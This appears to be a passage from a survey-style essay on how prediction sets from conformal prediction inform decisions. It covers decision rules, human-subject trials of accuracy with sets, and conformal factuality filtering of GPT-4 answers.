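Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies for using a set. The most demanding is Bayesian updating, which means starting from the known frequency of each disease and revising it according to how often the model returns this particular set for patients with that disease. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with such a patch, 20 have melanoma and 980 have psoriasis, and that the model returns the pair for 12 of the melanoma patients. If it also returns the pair for 49 of the psoriasis patients, the chance of melanoma given the pair is 12/61, or about 20%. If another model returns the pair for the same 12 melanoma patients but for 392 of the psoriasis patients, the chance is 12/404, or about 3%. The pair therefore calls for opposite decisions depending on which model returned it, even though the two models could have the same coverage.

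The coverage guarantee doesn't provide these frequencies. A hospital could estimate them from its calibration data, but ten possible diagnoses can form 1,023 different non-empty sets, and most of those would appear too rarely to give reliable estimates. Even with perfect frequencies, the doctor would assign the same chance of melanoma to every patient with the pair unless she could add her own observations. She would then need to know how far her evidence overlaps with the model's, because a dark, uneven border that had already affected the model's output should not count twice.

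A simpler strategy is to make a diagnosis first and then check whether the set contains it. Suppose a doctor's first guess is right 70% of the time, and the set contains her guess 90% of the time when it is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong. Finding her guess in the set then raises the chance that it is right to 89%. If the sets are larger and contain half of her wrong guesses, the chance is only 81%. This strategy works best when the set excludes most wrong answers, but it makes poor use of the other answers in the set. A doctor who guesses psoriasis and finds it in the set may prescribe home treatment without considering melanoma, which the set also contains.

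The doctor could also treat every condition in the set as equally likely. With two diseases, she gives each a 50% chance, home treatment has an expected loss of 10, and she refers the patient. But if the set contains melanoma and 24 harmless conditions, she would put the chance of melanoma at 4% and treat the patient at home. The extra conditions make the patient appear safer, even though a larger set usually means the model is less certain.

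Finally, she could choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the answers in the set. Home treatment could lead to a loss of 20 and a referral has a loss of 1, so she refers the patient. Robots that plan around pedestrians use the same strategy when they avoid every position in a prediction region.

The table compares three of these strategies with a doctor who knows the true chance of melanoma. It omits the Bayesian strategy because its result depends on the frequencies.

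| Strategy | Decision | Expected cost at 3% | Expected cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a guess of psoriasis | Treat both at home | 0.6 | 4 |
| Spread belief evenly | Refer both | 1 | 1 |
| Guard against the worst member | Refer both | 1 | 1 |
| Know the true chance | Treat one at home, refer the other | 0.6 | 1 |

The loss from referring both patients is small in this example. If each referral carried a loss of 10, home treatment would be better for both, but guarding against the worst answer in the set would still lead to two referrals.

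### Who needs only a set

Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets are the right summary for one kind of decision maker. This person doesn't want the lowest average cost. They want a ceiling on the cost that holds with high probability, and they want that ceiling to be as low as possible. In finance, this goal is called value at risk. If a(X) is the action for case X and ν(X) is the ceiling, the requirement is

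P(cost of a(X) when the truth is Y ≤ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − ε,

and the aim is to make the average of ν(X) as small as possible. (Kiyani and colleagues write this with utilities to be maximized, which is equivalent.)

They first suppose that someone else has built the sets and that the decision maker knows nothing about the truth except that the sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − ε. They judge each policy by how it performs under the data distribution that is least favourable to it among all those consistent with the coverage guarantee. If ε is below 0.5, the best policy by this standard is to choose the action whose worst cost over the members of the set is lowest, which they call the max-min rule.

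Their other main result is that, for this goal, a person who sees only a well-designed set can do as well as one who knows the whole distribution, even though the set leaves out the probabilities of its members. The proof starts with the best possible policy and its ceilings. For each case, the set contains every possible truth under which the policy's loss stays at or below the ceiling. The loss stays within the ceiling with probability at least 1 − ε, so the sets have coverage of at least 1 − ε. Applying the max-min rule to these sets then gives a ceiling at least as low as the original one.

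The sets in this proof depend on how bad each possible result of a decision would be for the person making it. Someone has to know this before building the sets, and a person who would rate the results differently may need different sets. Risk-Averse Calibration, the method for real data, designs the sets using these ratings and the model's probabilities, then calibrates them on held-out cases. If the data are exchangeable, the ceilings hold at the stated rate however bad the model is, but how low they are depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are.

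So the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary conformal set is enough for the doctor. It also applies to a goal she may not share, because a ceiling on loss that holds 90% of the time doesn't limit the loss in the other 10%. Suppose half of her patients have a 3% chance of melanoma, half have a 20% chance, and she chooses ε = 0.1. The policy with the lowest average ceiling treats as many patients at home as it can while keeping missed melanomas to 10% of all patients. Treating every low-risk patient at home uses 1.5 of those 10 percentage points, and the remaining 8.5 allow it to treat 85% of the high-risk patients at home too. The average expected loss is then about 2.1 per patient, compared with 0.8 if she treated all the low-risk patients at home and referred all the high-risk ones.

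This would be reckless, although the theory describes the decision maker as risk-averse. The policy at ε = 0.1 would be the same even if the loss from missing a melanoma were 2,000 instead of 20. A smaller ε helps, and at 0.015 the policy sends home exactly the low-risk patients. But to find that value, the doctor would have to work out how many patients belong in each group, and she could then decide without the sets.

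### Costs outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this weakness. They keep the expected cost as the goal and ask how high it could be if the truth lies in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. For an action whose worst cost is W_in over the members of the set and W_out over everything else, the answer is

worst expected cost = W_in + ε × max(W_out − W_in, 0).

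For each action, the least favourable distribution puts probability 1 − ε on the worst member of the set and ε on the worst outcome outside it. If nothing outside the set is worse, all the probability goes to the worst member. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under its least favourable distribution.

Suppose the doctor receives a set containing only psoriasis, with ε = 0.1. Under the max-min rule, she treats the patient at home, because that has zero loss if the patient has psoriasis. Under the new formula, home treatment gets 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 and referral gets 1, so she refers the patient. If ε is below 0.05, she treats the patient at home. For the set {psoriasis, melanoma}, both rules lead to a referral, so the new formula can't distinguish between the original two patients either.

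Wang and Dobriban derive the formula by assuming that the sets have the promised coverage for each input separately, though they acknowledge that such coverage is generally unattainable. They apply the formula to sets with only a marginal guarantee and rely on experiments to show that it helps.

They also work out which sets would be best for this goal if the true probabilities were known. The coverage of these sets may vary between patients, so the formula uses each patient's own error level. In the example with two equal groups of patients, this ideal version treats the low-risk group at home and refers the high-risk group, which gives the lowest average loss, 0.8. Their practical algorithm applies the overall ε to every set, so at ε = 0.1 it would refer both groups, with an average loss of 1.

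Their main experiment used chest X-rays with four labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. In one version, the penalty was 10 for doing nothing when a patient had pneumonia and 6 for testing a healthy patient. In the other, the penalties for the most serious errors were ten times as large. Suppose a set contains only "normal" and ε = 0.1. With the first penalties, doing nothing scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, below the 6 for more tests. With the larger penalties, it scores 0.1 × 100 = 10, so ordering more tests has the lower score.

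With the original costs, Wang and Dobriban's full method had a slightly higher average cost than Risk-Averse Calibration but made fewer critical mistakes, meaning choices with the highest possible cost for the patient's true condition. With the higher costs, Risk-Averse Calibration became much worse as ε grew, while their method nearly eliminated critical mistakes. They found a similar pattern in an experiment with driving images that they call a toy example.

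They also tested a method without sets, which calibrates the model's probabilities for the decision at hand and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. With the original loss values, it had the lowest average loss of any method but made far more critical mistakes. With the higher loss values, Wang and Dobriban's method nearly matched its average loss. These results support using sets to avoid critical mistakes, but they give little reason to prefer sets for someone who only wants a low average loss and has reasonably good probabilities.

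### Recht's objections

In a series of blog posts, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has questioned the value of marginal guarantees for decisions. Jessica Hullman summarizes his argument in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* and agrees with much of it. Part of his argument is that the guarantee is an average over inputs and calibration sets.

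John Cherian, in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, partly concedes the point about calibration sets. He compares the "+1" correction with the random variation between calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, leaving out the correction lowers average coverage by about 0.9 percentage points, while coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The correction therefore matters mainly when there are few calibration cases or ε is very small. Cherian thinks the real contribution of split conformal prediction is the choice of a good score and the use of held-out data. This gives someone deciding what to do with a set of answers a well-estimated error rate, but no ranking of the answers.

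Recht also objects that decisions often change the distribution. If a model predicts how a patch of skin will look in a month, and the doctor prescribes a cream because of the prediction, then past patches that weren't treated with the cream are no longer comparable. A robot calibrated on recordings of pedestrians has the same problem when people react to the robot. The theorems of Kiyani and colleagues and of Wang and Dobriban don't cover such cases, because in both the action affects the loss but not the true outcome.

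The objection is weaker when the model predicts something that is already settled. A referral doesn't change which disease the patient has today, but it can change who comes to the clinic next year, or which diagnoses specialists confirm and add to the calibration data, so the hospital would have to recalibrate. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) warns against assuming that the nonconformity score itself protects against changes in the distribution. The threshold still comes from the old cases, so the score alone doesn't provide that protection.

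Recht's most far-reaching objection is that people can often correct a bad decision later. "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong," he writes, in a passage that Hullman quotes. He argues that when this is possible, single predictions followed by corrections are enough for nearly optimal decisions.

In the diagnosis example, suppose the doctor sees every home-treated patient again after two weeks, and finding a melanoma at that visit reduces its harm from 20 to 4. Home treatment is now the better choice whenever the chance of melanoma is below 25%, so the patients with 3% and 20% chances should both go home. If the delay is more dangerous and the harm falls only to 15, the break-even point is 6.7%, and the doctor again needs to know which patient has the higher chance.

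Hullman doubts that the possibility of correction makes sets unnecessary. A hurried doctor who sees only the top prediction might overlook a condition that a set would have brought to mind. She adds that irrelevant members could distract the doctor, and that the effect has to be measured in people, as later experiments have done. In the comments on her post, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts Recht's argument for long series of small decisions, where a person can keep adapting, but not for one large decision with little chance of correction. He also asks what counts as a single prediction. A forecast that someone has a 60% chance of voting for a candidate could be reported as "60%" or as "yes", and "yes" leaves out much of what a person might need to make a decision.

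In *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman writes that she often finds an incomplete statement of uncertainty more useful than a single estimate, and argues that researchers should therefore compare how people use sets and the alternatives. Her argument reasonably answers the claim that sets are useless, but it doesn't supply the missing decision rule. One of her suggestions is not to show singletons or very small sets if people take them too seriously, whereas KnowNo relies on singletons.

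### When the members are texts

The lack of a ranking is an even greater problem for someone who asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong year, 0 for the right year, and 0.3 for declining to answer. If the set contains two years, stating either one could lead to a loss of 1, so under the max-min rule the chatbot declines. It declines even if one of the years has a 90% chance of being right, when stating that year would have an expected loss of only 0.1. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives the same result, because no year outside the set could lead to a greater loss than a wrong one inside it. Under both rules, the chatbot answers only when the set contains only one year, which is KnowNo's policy with declining in place of asking. If the chatbot can't decline, all the years in the set tie.

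A chatbot could show its own score beside each answer, but the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those scores, and a wrong answer can score higher than the right one, as in the prostate-cancer example from *Conformal Language Modeling*.

Designing the sets around how much each mistake would harm the user is also much harder for a chatbot than for a hospital. A hospital can agree on how harmful it is to miss a melanoma and apply that judgment to thousands of patients. A chatbot's provider rarely knows whether someone needs the year of an event for a pub quiz or a court filing, and can't list everything a person might do with an answer. Accurate probabilities would be useful in both cases. Kiyani and colleagues' theorem is sound, but its main condition usually doesn't hold for chatbots.

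Another difficulty is that the max-min rule doesn't suit sets of longer texts. A person using the rule treats the members of a set as possible states of the world and looks for an action that is acceptable in all of them. But five candidate summaries of a news article are alternatives, of which one or several may be good, and the reader wants the best. The guarantee that at least one is admissible doesn't help the reader find it, and usually no action suits all five.

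Recht's complaint about averages applies fully here, because the same model's coverage varied widely across collections of questions in Azizi's tests. An average over those collections would mean little to a person with one of the harder questions.

By contrast, his point about decisions changing the distribution hardly affects isolated factual questions, because nothing a reader does with the answer will change the date a treaty was signed. It matters more in a conversation, where each reply influences the next question, and when people learn to trust a system and start asking it harder questions.

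People have less need of a guarantee when they can easily detect a mistake and correct it later. A programmer can run a generated function against test cases and ask for another if it fails, so a single answer may be enough. A set is also easy to use here, because the programmer can test every function in it and keep one that passes. Someone who asks for the year of a treaty can look it up elsewhere, but the chatbot has then saved them little work. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not discover that the answer is wrong until after taking them.

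## Do people decide better when they are shown prediction sets?

A prediction set may help people choose well even though it doesn't tell them which member to choose. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues note that researchers had mostly assumed that sets help, without testing it. They criticise an early experiment by Babbar and colleagues because the experimenters picked the images by hand, which broke the coverage guarantee. Larger trials have since measured how accurately people label pictures and short texts with and without sets.

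### Sets that vary in size

Cresswell and colleagues pre-registered their trial, publishing their plan before they collected data. They recruited 450 people online and gave each person one of three tasks. In the first, people saw a photo of a household object, taken from an awkward angle, for 0.22 seconds and chose its name from a list of 20. The second task was to choose which of ten emotions a comment from the discussion site Reddit expressed. The third was to choose which of 20 categories, such as politician or body of water, a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence belonged to.

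For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Any list of likely answers might help, so the top-three group was included to test whether conformal sets help more. Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the right answer was among the model's top three and calibrated the conformal sets to the same coverage. Neither group that saw a set was shown the model's ranking or probabilities, and both could choose a label outside the set.

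The table gives each gain in accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Model's first answer right | Coverage: sets of three, conformal | Average conformal set | Gain over sets of three | Gain over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0%, 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
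| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4%, 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3%, 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with sets of three, or about two more right answers out of 50. The p-values for the gains over sets of three were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008. These come from one-sided tests, but all three would still be below 0.05 if doubled. Cresswell and colleagues changed their statistical test and replaced one dataset after registering the plan, and they explain both changes.

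The sets had no consistent effect on speed. People with conformal sets were clearly faster on the name task (d = 0.9 against both other groups). On the emotion task, people without help had the shortest average time, though the differences could be due to chance.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with 50 new people and a less efficient calibration, which raised the average set size from 2.49 emotions to 2.77. Accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but they saw fewer sets with a single answer. When the experimenters used an image model whose first answer was right only 61.1% of the time, people with conformal sets did much worse, again largely because fewer sets had a single answer.

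So people benefited most when the method gave them one answer. No group in the trial saw only the model's first answer, so the trial can't show whether people do better with sets than with that answer alone. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people who used its sets. Someone who always accepted its first answer on the emotion task would have scored 67.2%, eight points more than the people with conformal sets.

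The sets contained the right answer in about 92% of cases, so those people must have passed over it in at least a third of all cases. Some of these choices were debatable. For the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the set contained admiration, approval and optimism. The official answer was optimism, but approval seems reasonable too. The model had learned from labels in the same collection, which gave it an advantage on such cases.

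### One answer, ten answers or a set

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared sets with single answers in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 people in the United States, who each labelled 16 photos from a searchable list of 1,000 labels. A quarter of the participants saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with ε = 0.05. The set listed its members in order of the model's confidence but showed no probabilities.

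Each person saw 16 photos, 12 of which were altered, for example with heavy blur or artificial frost. The model had not been trained or calibrated on such photos. Zhang and colleagues also balanced the photos by how hard they were for the model and by the size of their prediction sets.

Overall, people were right 41% of the time without predictions, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with a prediction set. They took about 20 minutes, and slightly longer with ten answers or a set than with one answer or none. The table of estimated accuracies shows large differences between kinds of photo.

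| Photos (average set size) | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, smaller sets (8) | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy (5 or 28) | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets (30) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets (91) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy altered photos, all three displays always contained the right answer, but people did ten points worse with a set than with the top answer alone. On the hard altered photos with smaller sets, which still averaged 30 labels, people with a set were right nearly twice as often as people without help. With sets of 91 labels, this advantage disappeared, although the sets contained the right answer for 90% of the photos.

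Poor predictions also lowered people's scores. For the last group of photos, the top ten predictions contained the right label only 20% of the time, and people who saw them scored 22 points lower than people who saw no predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions on such photos, though a system would have to recognise them first.

Two features of the design favoured sets on the hard altered photos. The experimenters defined "hard" by how badly the model did, and its top answer was right for none of these photos in one group and one in ten in the other, so people shown the top answer nearly always saw a wrong one. The sets also contained the right answer for 95% of the altered photos that people saw, but this share ranged from 72% to 91% in the full collections with the same alterations. In ordinary use, more of the sets would have lacked the right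 answer.

The sets also lacked the probabilities that the other two displays included. People who saw "98%" beside the top answer had a reason to accept it quickly. The lower accuracy with sets on easy photos may come from the missing probabilities as much as from the extra labels.

Across all the unaltered photos, people were right 73% of the time when shown a prediction set, 74% when shown the top answer and 76% when shown ten answers. The model alone scored 73%. This trial therefore gives no reason to prefer a set to one answer with a probability when inputs are familiar.

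Participants didn't value the sets more highly either. When Zhang and colleagues asked how much they would pay for the same display in another round, the averages were $1.84 for ten answers, $1.78 for a set and $1.70 for the top answer. People who saw sets had earned slightly more from right answers than the other groups.

### Making people choose from the set

In both trials, people could ignore the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested what happens when they can't. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 noisy images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. Under the strict rule, people had to choose a label from the set. Under the lenient rule, they could also select "Other" and then pick any of the remaining labels. If the set was empty, people could choose any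 label under both rules.

People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that the strict rule gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive error level.

This happens because people leave the set at the wrong times. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 sets contain the right label, and that under the lenient rule people choose "Other" for 40 of these. All 40 answers are wrong. For the 50 sets that lack the right label, people can answer correctly only by noticing that it is missing and naming it themselves. If they do this for 20 images, the strict rule loses those 20 right answers. It still produces more right answers overall if people would have answered more than 20 of the other 40 images correctly by staying in the set.

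Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support this explanation by counting two kinds of answers given under the lenient rule. Cases in which people chose correctly although the set lacked the right label were consistently rarer than cases in which they chose wrongly although the set contained it. This doesn't fully confirm the explanation, because some of the wrong answers were probably labels in the set, which the strict rule would still allow.

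Under the strict rule, a person can't be right if the set lacks the right label, even if they know the answer. With ε = 0.05, accuracy can't rise much above 95%, however skilled the person is. When the set contains only one label, the model determines the answer and the person can only confirm it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare this restriction to automatic systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions. But a doctor who can see a melanoma would be unlikely to accept a system that allowed only a diagnosis of psoriasis. The experiment measured accuracy but didn't address who should be responsible for a mistake that the person wasn't allowed to correct.

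Requiring people to choose from the prediction set may also help little where they rarely choose an answer outside it. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, people chose from the conformal set 92% of the time without such a rule, so the rule would have changed at most 8% of answers.

### Choosing the error level for the person

A designer who cares about people's accuracy can tune the error level ε instead of fixing it in advance. A lower ε excludes fewer right answers but produces larger sets, from which people choose less reliably. People do best at a level somewhere between the extremes, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for it by observing people's answers.

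With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one separately would take many answers. The search needs fewer because the sets are nested, so every stricter set is part of the more lenient ones. It also relies on the assumption that a person who picks the right label from a set would have picked it from any smaller set that still contains it. One right answer then shows what would have happened at every stricter threshold. Testing the middle threshold first and halving what remains gives some information about all 120 thresholds from about seven answers.

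Nobody can check this assumption directly, because a person can see an image for the first time only once. The trial does support a weaker version about averages. When the sets contained the right label, people chose more accurately from smaller sets than from larger ones, except on the easier images.

### Are conformal sets the best ones to show?

De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, prove that conformal prediction sometimes can't produce the best set for a person who must choose from it. Their example has three labels, here called A, B and C, and a model whose probabilities are correct. The table shows the weights that describe how the person tends to choose. If a label isn't in the set, the person chooses among the remaining labels with probabilities proportional to their weights.

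| Right label | Probability | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

This person never confuses B with C but often mistakes either one for A. If the set is {B, C}, they are right whenever the truth is B or C, which is 60% of the time. The usual scores add labels in order of probability, so the only conformal sets available are {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} and the empty set. With all three labels, the person is right with probability

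0.40 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49.

The other two sets give 0.40 and 0.41. The best set therefore leaves out the most probable label. Its coverage is only 60%, yet it leads to better decisions than the full set, which has coverage of 100%. The average is higher, but every case whose right label is A now ends in an error. If A were a disease, such a set would be hard to justify to the patients who have it.

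The best set is also hard to compute. De Toni and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient method can find it or even come close, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. With 16 labels, a program can check all 65,535 non-empty sets, but with 1,000 labels there are too many to check.

Their alternative is a greedy algorithm that adds one label at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the person's estimated accuracy, and keeps the best set it finds. The estimate combines the model's probabilities with a table of how often people confuse each pair of labels when they work alone. By this estimate, the chosen set is always at least as good as the conformal one.

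De Toni and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, whose choices they modelled on real people's mistakes with the same 16 kinds of noisy image. The table compares the greedy sets with the best of four conformal methods.

| Noise in the images | No help | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Second lowest | 85.9% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Second highest | 77.1% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
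| Highest | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy sets added at most 1.4 percentage points to what conformal sets achieved. Even this gain may be overstated, because the simulated people followed exactly the choice model that the greedy method assumed. The gains were larger in separate tests on artificial data, especially when the simulated person was poor at the task. In those tests, the greedy sets were larger on average than the conformal ones but two to three times less likely to contain both the right label and the one people most often mistook for it, so the combination of labels in a set can matter more than the number of labels.

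### Who benefits from the sets?

The average gain in accuracy doesn't hold for every object. In Cresswell and colleagues' object task, the model was bad at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people who saw its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people who worked alone. The researchers warn that a model's biases could pass to its users in this way. On backpacks, books, candles and sandals, people with sets sometimes did better than either the model or people without help.

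The same could happen with groups of patients. Suppose doctors are right 60% of the time without help, 90% with a singleton and 60% with a set of three. If 80% of the sets for group A are singletons and the rest are sets of three, accuracy for A rises to 84%. If only 30% of the sets for group B are singletons, accuracy for B rises to 69%. Both groups benefit, but the sets create a 15-point gap in accuracy between them.

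Calibrating each group separately would give both groups the same coverage, but it wouldn't necessarily close this gap. If the original sets missed the right answer too often in group B, its sets would have to grow, and people choose less accurately from larger sets. Group A's sets might shrink, leaving even more of them with a single answer.

There is less evidence about which users benefit. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez split their participants into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, and both halves were more accurate with smaller sets. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiments, accuracy didn't clearly differ by age or sex, but two thirds of the participants were in their twenties, and the comparison doesn't show whether sets help older people as much as younger ones.

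### What the percentage seems to promise

Each set in the emotion task came with the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". The 92% is an average over all comments, but this wording applies it to the single comment on the screen. People saw the same figure whether the set held one emotion or several, although Cresswell and colleagues caution in the same paper that the guarantee may not hold for examples with large sets.

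Hullman and colleagues criticise applied papers in which researchers also make this mistake. In medicine, it could lead a doctor to rule out a disease because it isn't in the set, even if the tool's coverage is much lower for people with the patient's skin tone.

The error from applying the 95% figure to a single photo depends on how much coverage varies. For Zhang and colleagues' unaltered photos, coverage stayed between 94.6% and 97.8% in every band of set sizes they report, so the error would be small. For photos with the worst kind of blur, coverage was 72%, so someone who expected one miss in 20 would get more than one in four.

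People in Cresswell and colleagues' trial appear to have taken the stated coverage seriously. They chose an answer from the conformal set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases on the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. With sets of three answers, they chose from the set slightly more often than the stated coverage on every task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size may better convey when to trust them. But the matching rates don't show that people rejected the sets that lacked the correct answer, since someone could match 92% coverage by choosing outside the set at random 8% of the time.

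The participants also saw the right answer after every response, so they could check the stated rate over 50 or 100 examples. A doctor may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis, and a person who asks a chatbot a question may never learn whether the answer was right.

Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether people treat labels outside a set as impossible, but their participants relied heavily on the sets. Among people who saw sets, 90% chose all their answers from them for unaltered photos, and 48% did so for altered photos.

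### From labels to written answers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call their participants experts, but all three trials recruited ordinary people through Prolific, an online platform. Their study cost £7,150 without any professionals, and they expect a trial of similar size with doctors to be expensive. Hullman and colleagues warn against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or algorithm works best for people in general. The best choice may depend on the task, the stakes and what people already know.

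The tasks also differ from asking a chatbot a question. Every picture or text had one official label, at most a few words long, from a fixed list. People could compare the labels with the photo or comment in front of them, and Zhang and colleagues also provided an example photo for each label. A person asking a chatbot for an unfamiliar fact usually has no such help.

Longer candidates are also likely to make the choice harder. When people were given sets of about 91 labels, they found the right label for only half of the hard altered photos, and five candidate paragraphs can easily contain more words than 91 labels.

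## Can the guarantee be given to one answer instead of a set?

If the coverage guarantee applied to a single text, users would not have to choose among candidate paragraphs. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method for this called conformal factuality. The software deletes doubtful claims from a language model's answer until everything left is true at a chosen rate, such as 80% of the time. The user gets an ordinary text, usually shorter than the original answer.

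### A sentence that stands for a set

Mohri and Hashimoto explain the idea with the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm, in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Suppose a model answers "Lincoln was born in Kentucky". The more specific statements that imply (entail) this sentence form a set, which includes his being born in Louisville, Kentucky, and his being born on Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The sentence is right exactly when its set contains the full answer. The set for "Lincoln was born in Louisville" doesn't contain the full answer, so that sentence is wrong.

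If y* is the full truth and E(y) is the set of all statements that entail the text y, then

y is right exactly when y* ∈ E(y).

E(y) is the set of statements that entail the text y, so y is right whenever E(y) contains the truth. If conformal prediction makes E(y) contain the truth in 80% of cases, y is right in 80% of cases. E(y) is infinite, but nobody has to list its members because the user sees only y.

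A vaguer text has a larger set because more statements entail it. Every statement that entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" also entails "Lincoln was born in the United States", and so does a statement that he was born in any other state. An empty text makes no claim, so every statement entails it, and its set corresponds to a prediction set that keeps every candidate. Back-off makes the model's original answer progressively less specific, down to the empty text if necessary, and calibration determines how far to go.

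### Deleting claims

Mohri and Hashimoto back off by deleting claims:

1. A language model writes an answer.
2. The software splits the answer into separate claims.
3. It gives each claim a score, which is higher for claims that seem more likely to be true.
4. It deletes every claim that doesn't score above a threshold.
5. It merges the remaining claims into a text.

In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the claims that were left. The most promising way to score a claim was to sample five more answers to the same question and count how many supported it.

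Calibration requires answers in which someone has marked each claim as true or false. The safe threshold of an answer is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, because deleting everything up to that score leaves only true claims. If an answer has no false claims, its safe threshold is 0. Suppose nine calibration answers have these safe thresholds, in order of size:

0, 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

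With ε = 0.2, (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest value, 0.70. The software applies it to a new answer with four claims.

| Claim | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln was the 16th president of the United States | 0.95 | Keep |
| He led the Union in the Civil War | 0.80 | Keep |
| He practised law in Illinois | 0.60 | Delete |
| He was born in Idaho | 0.30 | Delete |

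The false claim about Idaho is gone, and so is the true one about Illinois.

The same ranking argument as for prediction sets shows that the new answer's own safe threshold is at most 0.70 with probability at least 8/10. In those cases, the software deletes every false claim. With ε = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth value, 0.90, and only the first claim would remain. With ε = 0.05, the formula requires a tenth value, but there are only nine, so the software would delete every claim.

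A text with one false claim among 20 counts as a failure, just like a text that is entirely false. Mohri and Hashimoto also proved a weaker guarantee, which requires only a chosen fraction of the remaining claims to be true, but they found that it saved few claims from removal.

### What GPT-4's answers lost

They tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three collections and checked GPT-4's claims by hand. FActScore has prompts for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, Natural Questions has real Google searches, and MATH has competition problems. The paper reports somewhat different gains in its introduction and its detailed results, and the shares of claims kept come from the detailed results.

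| Collection | Fully right answers, introduction | Fully right answers, detailed results | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 30% → 80% | about 25% → 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% → 93% | up about 15 points | about three quarters |
| MATH | 75% → 95% | up about 15 points | about 90% |

These figures describe GPT-4 as it was in the winter of 2023–24 and come from small samples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on half the prompts and tested on the other half, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

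One of the mathematics problems asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 took i⁻²⁵ to be i instead of −i, so it answered 3i. The filter removed the wrong step and the conclusion, leaving i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which a student could finish.

Other answers lost nearly everything. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a Romanian activist and historian, but the filtered version only gave his years of birth and death and described him as a political activist from Bessarabia. For Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, the filter removed every claim, and the software recommended a search engine.

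### True answers that mislead

Any true part of an answer satisfies the guarantee, even if leaving out the rest makes it misleading. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed several people with that name, including a blues musician, a politician and an American football player. The filtered answer described only the musician. A reader asking about the football player would get true statements about the wrong man, without the original answer's warning that the name was ambiguous.

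Omissions can be dangerous in medicine. If a filter keeps the sentence recommending a vaccine but deletes the one about a second dose, the reader may stop after the first dose. A doctor would call this bad advice, but it counts as a success under the guarantee.

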